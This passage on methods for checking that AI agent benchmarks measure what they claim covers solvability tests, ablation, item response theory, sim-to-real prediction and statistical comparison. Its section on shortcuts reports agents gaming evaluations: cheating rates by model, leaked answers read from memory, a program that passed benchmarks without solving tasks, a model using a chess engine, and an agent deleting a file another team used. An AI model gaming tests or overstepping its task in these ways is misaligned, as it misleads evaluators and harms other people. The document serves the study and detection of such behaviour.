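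The most suggestive detail is that the model stated the rules before its first move, when it couldn't yet have learned them from playing that game. Ning considers the pattern consistent with training on data from the genre. But broad knowledge of ordinary video games could produce the same behaviour, and results on Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Because the benchmark is private, other researchers can't easily check whether its games are unfamiliar in the way the test requires.

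The different sizes of the gains are also weaker evidence than they seem. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, so an agent that goes from taking four times as many actions as a human to taking twice as many raises its level score from 6% to 25%. It may also reach later levels, which carry more weight. A moderate improvement in ability can therefore produce a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 and a small one on a test with a more even scale.

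The scores would still reflect real learning if an agent had trained on the genre. An agent that practises on many puzzle games and then solves new ones has learned a skill, as has an agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels. It is less clear how far that skill extends. The foundation acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Witness gives some reason to think that Opus 5's skill was narrower than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested, but it isn't evidence about Astra, which came later and scored far higher.

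## Checking that a suite measures what it claims

A suite may not measure what its name suggests. Agents may fail a "memory test" because the instructions are unclear, or pass it because the answer is on the internet. Evaluators can look for such faults with six checks. The sensible first check is whether the tasks work at all, because a precise comparison of two agents is worthless if a program can pass by doing nothing.

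### Solvable, but not by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that a passing mark shows that the agent solved the task. They examined ten popular benchmarks for language-model agents and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

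Their clearest example is the airline part of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. A program that returns nothing passes these tasks because it leaves the booking unchanged. It passed 38% of the airline tasks overall, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why the change is impossible would prevent such a program from passing.

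*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs two checks on every task in a large collection of computer-generated command-line jobs. The no-op test runs the scoring program on an untouched computer, and nothing may pass. The oracle test runs it after a reference solution has been carried out, and everything must pass. When the suite is meant for adaptive agents, a random player is a useful third check, as in ARC-AGI-3. In the five-by-five grid with the invisible goal, for example, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the goal, so a generous time limit would let it pass.

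A task can pass the no-op and oracle tests and still be unfair. In SETA, one model writes the reference solution and the scoring program, so the two may share an assumption that the instructions leave out. Suppose the scoring program looks for results.csv, but the instructions don't give that name. The reference solution passes, while a competent agent that chooses another name fails. Shen and colleagues therefore had a second model examine the tasks that every attempt had failed and separate the hard ones from the badly designed. It found 94 design flaws, about 2%. The audit would miss a flawed task if any agent had guessed the file name.

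Many game and robot tests have no reference solution to show that they can be solved. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of trained policies to check this. Each test case starts a small Atari-style game from a chosen state, and a policy fails if its game ends within ten steps. The method keeps a case only if at least one policy passes it. Across four games and two ways of generating cases, it confirmed about 40% to 90% of the candidates as solvable.

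Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining cases are impossible, but some may only be too hard for the policies they had. Discarding all of them leaves only cases that current agents can solve. A designer who expects stronger agents could leave the unconfirmed cases out of the score and try them again later.

### Removing the ability

Even if a task is solvable, it may not require the ability it is named for. *DolphinBench* (2026), which tests the memory of language-model agents, sets a suitable standard: an agent should be able to solve each test with perfect memory but not without memory.

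The usual way to check whether a suite measures what it claims is ablation, or removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, did this with the agent Agent-S2 on 40 tasks. Removing the agent's short-term and long-term memory cut its success rate from 27.5% (11 tasks) to 5.0% (two tasks). The two tasks it completed without memory may not require it, so they are worth checking.

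A large drop is not enough, because removing any part of an agent may damage everything it does. The evaluator also needs comparison tests that are similar in length, controls and scenery but don't require memory. Suppose two suites give these results:

| | Memory tests, intact agent | Memory tests, memory removed | Comparison tests, intact agent | Comparison tests, memory removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
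| Suite A | 70% | 20% | 75% | 72% |
| Suite B | 70% | 20% | 75% | 30% |

After the ablation, scores on the memory tests drop by 50 points in both suites. In suite A, the comparison tests fall by only 3 points, so 47 points of the drop are specific to the memory tests. In suite B, only 5 points are specific to the memory tests, so most of the drop reflects general damage to the agent.

An evaluator can also supply the information that memory would have provided. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment memory-improvable if agents do better when given more information about its state, with other factors roughly equal. One example is Battleship on a five-by-five grid. In the hardest version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the "perfect memory" version, it sees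 a record of all its hits and misses. A third version also reveals the ships.

In the hardest version, the floor is the score of an agent without memory, and the ceiling is the score of an agent with the full record. If the floor is 20% and the ceiling is 80%, an agent with its own memory that scores 65% has closed three-quarters of the gap. The version with visible ships is a poor ceiling because even perfect memory would not reveal where the ships are.

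The gap can disappear or reverse for reasons unrelated to memory. In a common set of simulated walking tasks, designers hide either the positions or the speeds of the body's parts, so the agent has to infer them from earlier steps. Tao and colleagues trained agents on these tasks with 30 random seeds. On two of the bodies, recurrent agents that saw only positions did better than agents without memory that saw everything. Recovering the hidden speeds cannot explain that lead, because the agents without memory already had them. The type of network was probably responsible. Tao and colleagues also found that performance depended on network width and the number of environment copies run in parallel, and they recommend fixing such settings across all algorithms in a comparison.

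Even when ablation shows that a group of tests needs memory, a higher score does not necessarily mean more memory. The tests may all need the same small amount and differ only in how much steering or reading they involve.

### Difficulty and ability

If a suite measures degrees of an ability, stronger agents should pass more of its items than weaker ones, and items that demand more should be harder. Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, expresses the relation between ability and difficulty as a curve. A common version is

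$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates agents on either side of that difficulty. Take an item with b at 0. If a is 2, an agent with ability 1 passes 88% of the time and an agent with ability −1 passes 12% of the time. If a is 0.3, they pass 57% and 43% of the time, and the item hardly distinguishes between them.

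A negative value of *a* means that stronger agents do worse, which usually indicates a fault such as a wrong answer key. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for similar oddities in pilot runs. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

Test cases can be very hard without distinguishing well between policies. When Betten and colleagues selected the 2,500 hardest cases in the game Asterix, their 20 evaluation policies failed about 95% of the time. A single policy accounted for 91% of the passes, so the cases mostly separated that policy from the other 19. Choosing hard cases from many different kinds of situation spread the passes almost evenly across the policies.

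Designers' difficulty labels also need checking against results. Shen and colleagues had a model rewrite existing tasks to make them easier or harder, then measured how often the small model Qwen3-8B passed the tests before and after. Of the tasks meant to become easier, 77% did, and of those meant to become harder, 60% did. These figures may overstate how well the rewriting works, because the method picks tasks for simplification that the model has failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the model would tend to pass more often on a second measurement even if the tasks were unchanged.

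*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* points out a drawback of using item response theory to evaluate AI. The theory estimates difficulty and ability from a population of test-takers, so an agent's estimated ability can change when new agents are added. It also needs results from many agents, and its difficulty estimates do not explain what makes an item difficult.

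The paper's alternative, a measurement layout, starts from the demands of each task. Its first trial used 69 simple food-finding tasks from the Animal-AI competition and 68 of the competition's entrants. The researchers described each task by the food's size, its distance, and whether it lay to the left, to the right or behind the agent. Leaving out some terms, the layout predicts success as

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx \sigma(N - d_N)\,\times\,\sigma(V - d_V), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

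Here N and V are the agent's abilities in navigation and vision, and $d_N$ and $d_V$ are the task's demands on them. The multiplication reflects the assumption that skill in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If navigation exceeds its demand by 2 and vision falls short by 2, the two factors are 0.88 and 0.12, and the agent passes about 11% of the time. The full layout also includes a preference for left or right and a noise term for failures that the demands don't explain.

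A program then infers the abilities that would best explain an agent's passes and failures. The entrant Juohmaru passed 54% of the tasks, and it succeeded less often as the food became smaller and more distant. Another entrant, sparklemotion, passed 36%, but its results bore little relation to the demands, so its score is weak evidence about how well it sees or steers. The two percentages alone would not show this difference between the agents.

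To test the layout, the researchers repeatedly set aside a fifth of the tasks and predicted entrants' results on them. For entrants with success rates between 20% and 70%, these predictions were more accurate than those based on each entrant's overall success rate.

The paper's object permanence trial, which used 30 artificial agents, was harder. One team designed the agents, and a second team, which didn't know the agents' abilities, tried to infer them from the results. The second team described about three-quarters of the agents correctly and was particularly good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent.

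The method did not detect the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the food was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. Because the layout had no variable for the type of task, the method attributed the agent's failures on other tasks to a lack of object permanence and to trouble with platforms. The method can infer only explanations that the designers included in the layout. No statistical method can expose a trick that works on every item in the suite, so the designer has to add items on which the trick fails.

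### Prediction outside the suite

Even if a suite's items are sound, its scores may poorly predict how well an agent will do the job an owner has in mind. The direct way to check is to score several agents both on the suite and in real use, and see whether the results agree.

This check is important in robotics because real trials are slow. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often test a robot manipulation policy in only 10 to 60 trials. A simulator can run thousands, but the paper describes simulation as an imperfect proxy because simulated and real conditions differ. An evaluator who wants to rely on a simulator should therefore test a group of policies both in simulation and on real robots, and publish the correlation between the results, the number of policies and the number of real trials per policy.

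The number of policies matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is no linear relation. A standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| Policies tested | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

With only five policies, a simulator that predicts almost nothing about real performance could still show a correlation of 0.9 with it. Running thousands more simulated trials would not help, because the correlation would still be based on only five policies.

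Too few real trials cause the opposite error. If the policies' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each policy gets 20 real trials, chance adds about 11 points of noise to each real result. Even a perfect simulator would then have a correlation of only about 0.8 with the real results.

A correlation also doesn't reflect the general level of the scores. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation and 50%, 40% and 30% in reality, the correlation is exactly 1. The simulator can then help the owner choose between the policies, but it is a poor guide to whether any of them is ready for use. Adding a few policies that fail in both settings easily raises the correlation, but doesn't make the simulator any better at separating good policies, which is usually what the owner needs.

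The same check applies to agents without bodies, as in the comparison of Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness.

A suite can predict performance without measuring the ability it is named for. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so an arithmetic test might predict which model will run a warehouse best. That may be enough for an owner who only wants to pick a model, but a developer who wants to improve the model's memory also needs the ablation.

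### Shortcuts and leaked answers

An agent can also pass a sound task by finding the answer instead of working it out. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests whether memory helps coding agents, using 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults whose fixes are public. With unrestricted web access and no memory, the agent solved 93.3% of the tasks, often by retrieving the published solution, which left almost no room for memory to help. The benchmark therefore isolates the agent from such sources. In the runs used to sort the tasks, the agent solved 211 of them (61%) at least twice.

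Answers can leak from inside the test as well. Zhu and colleagues describe how a fault in KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. In April 2026, Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers had built a program that earned full marks on six agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Trying to break the scoring this way before release is a natural extension of the no-op test.

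After the runs, someone has to read what the agents did. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool that searches records of past evaluations for cheating. People reviewed every successful case of cheating counted in CAISI's report. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, warns that the tool may have missed some cases, so the counts may understate how often the models cheated.

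*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks. When an agent takes one, the environment records it automatically, so no person or model has to interpret the run. The planted shortcuts also provide known cases for testing other detectors. If a reviewer finds only 40 of 50 known cases, the reviewer's verdicts that other runs are clean deserve less trust. However, an agent that avoids the planted shortcuts may still take others.

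Cheating rates differ widely between current models. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. When an agent cheats in more than half of its runs, a pass means little until someone has inspected the run.

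These rates depend on the test as much as on the model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The next most honest model had a rate of 39%, and Grok had 78%. Opus 5.5's rate was far below Grok's on both tests, but an evaluator cannot apply either test's rates to a different suite.

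The rate also depends on how clearly the instructions state what is allowed. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was told that the test measured its ability to play chess. A chess engine was available on the same computer, and the model used it in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of the model's "own ability" as its own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts and lost every game. Five attempts is a small sample, but the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to attribute to chance. Evaluators should therefore state the rule before counting violations. The original runs still did not measure the model's chess ability, whether or not using the engine was cheating.

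Inspecting a run cannot reliably show whether the model memorised an answer in training, because recall may leave no trace. Testing the model on new tasks can reveal memorisation if the evaluator accounts for differences in difficulty. Suppose a model passes 80% of the old tasks and 60% of the new ones, while people who have seen neither set pass 90% and 85%. Harder tasks may account for about 5 points of the model's 20-point drop. Leaked answers could explain the other 15 or so, though unfamiliar content could also account for some of them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to delay memorisation.

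*Automating ML for Science* (2026) combines several of these precautions in a test of agents that try to improve published machine-learning results. The researchers closed the shortcuts they found in pilot runs. The agent has no access to the final test data, and a separate agent calculates the score with standard code. Another agent inspects each run for attempts to game the evaluation, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human judgement. They say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

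### Differences larger than chance

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80 of 100 independent trials and agent B in 70 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.061$$

and the 95% interval is 10 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2 to +22 points. A may be much better than B, but the data are also compatible with B being slightly better. With 20 trials each, as is common for real robots, the same success rates would give an interval from −17 to +37.

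To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size with a standard test at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 290 trials per agent. Using the same starting conditions for both agents can reduce that number. If both agents face the same 100 conditions, and A alone succeeds in 15 while B alone succeeds in 5, the difference is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to between +1.5 and +18.5. The comparison is more precise because conditions that are easy or hard for both agents no longer add noise.

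These intervals concern two particular trained agents. A claim that one learning algorithm is better than another has to allow for differences between training runs, because the same algorithm may produce a good agent with one random seed and a poor one with the next. With m training runs and k test episodes for each, the variance of an algorithm's average success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{mk}$$

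Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. In the table, both algorithms get the same design, and their average success rates are again 80% and 70%. The true success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Design for each algorithm | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 5 training runs, 20 episodes each | −7 to +27 |
| 5 training runs, unlimited episodes | −2 to +22 |
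| 20 training runs, 5 episodes each | −3 to +23 |

The first and last designs both use 100 episodes, but the last gives a narrower interval because it samples more training runs. An evaluator who treated the 100 episodes from five runs as independent trials would report −2 to +22 and overstate the precision. The true interval for five runs is wider still, because the evaluator must also estimate the spread between runs from only five examples. Extra runs don't correct for settings the designer tuned on the scored runs, a problem that also arises when designers tune over a whole lifetime.

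Checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference is significant makes false positives more common. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator tests all the results so far at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of declaring a difference at some point is about 14%.

Sequential testing allows for repeated checks. Snyder and colleagues propose a method called N-SCORE, which resembles a series of bets that the new policy is better than the old one. The stake starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the old one, it becomes

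$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big(1 + \xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big)$$

The size of the bet, ξ, lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every pair and stop when it reaches 20, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

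The number of pairs needed depends on the difference between the true success rates. If the rates are 90% and 30%, a well-chosen bet brings the stake to 20 after roughly nine pairs. If they are 80% and 70%, it takes roughly 225, so a close contest still requires many trials even with sequential testing. Bets that are too large can keep the stake from growing. With ξ fixed at 0.5 in the close contest, for example, the gains and losses almost cancel. N-SCORE avoids this by adjusting the bet as results accumulate.

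Snyder and colleagues tried the method on more than 4,500 real robot trials and 2,000 simulated ones. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential method for simple pass-or-fail results. Much of the second reduction comes from giving partial credit. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a robot that completes nine-tenths of a task gets the same result as one that never moves, while a progress score distinguishes them quickly.

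Partial credit can also change which policy ranks first. A robot policy that always completes nine-tenths of the task averages 0.9 progress, while one that finishes half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5. The second is better for an owner who needs finished tasks. Running more trials will not fix a measure that rewards the wrong thing, just as repeating τ-bench would not remove the do-nothing program's passes.

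If the stake never reaches 20, the policies may still differ, because the evaluator may have run too few trials to detect a difference. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the difference, because a lucky streak makes stopping more likely. An evaluator who needs to know how much better the new policy is should run a fresh set of trials after the test ends.

Comparing many agents creates more chances for error. Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models, which makes 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally prone to cheating, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, and that interval includes the rates of several neighbouring models. Opus 5.5's rate is clearly different from Grok 4.7's 50.9%, but the exact order of the models near the top is uncertain.
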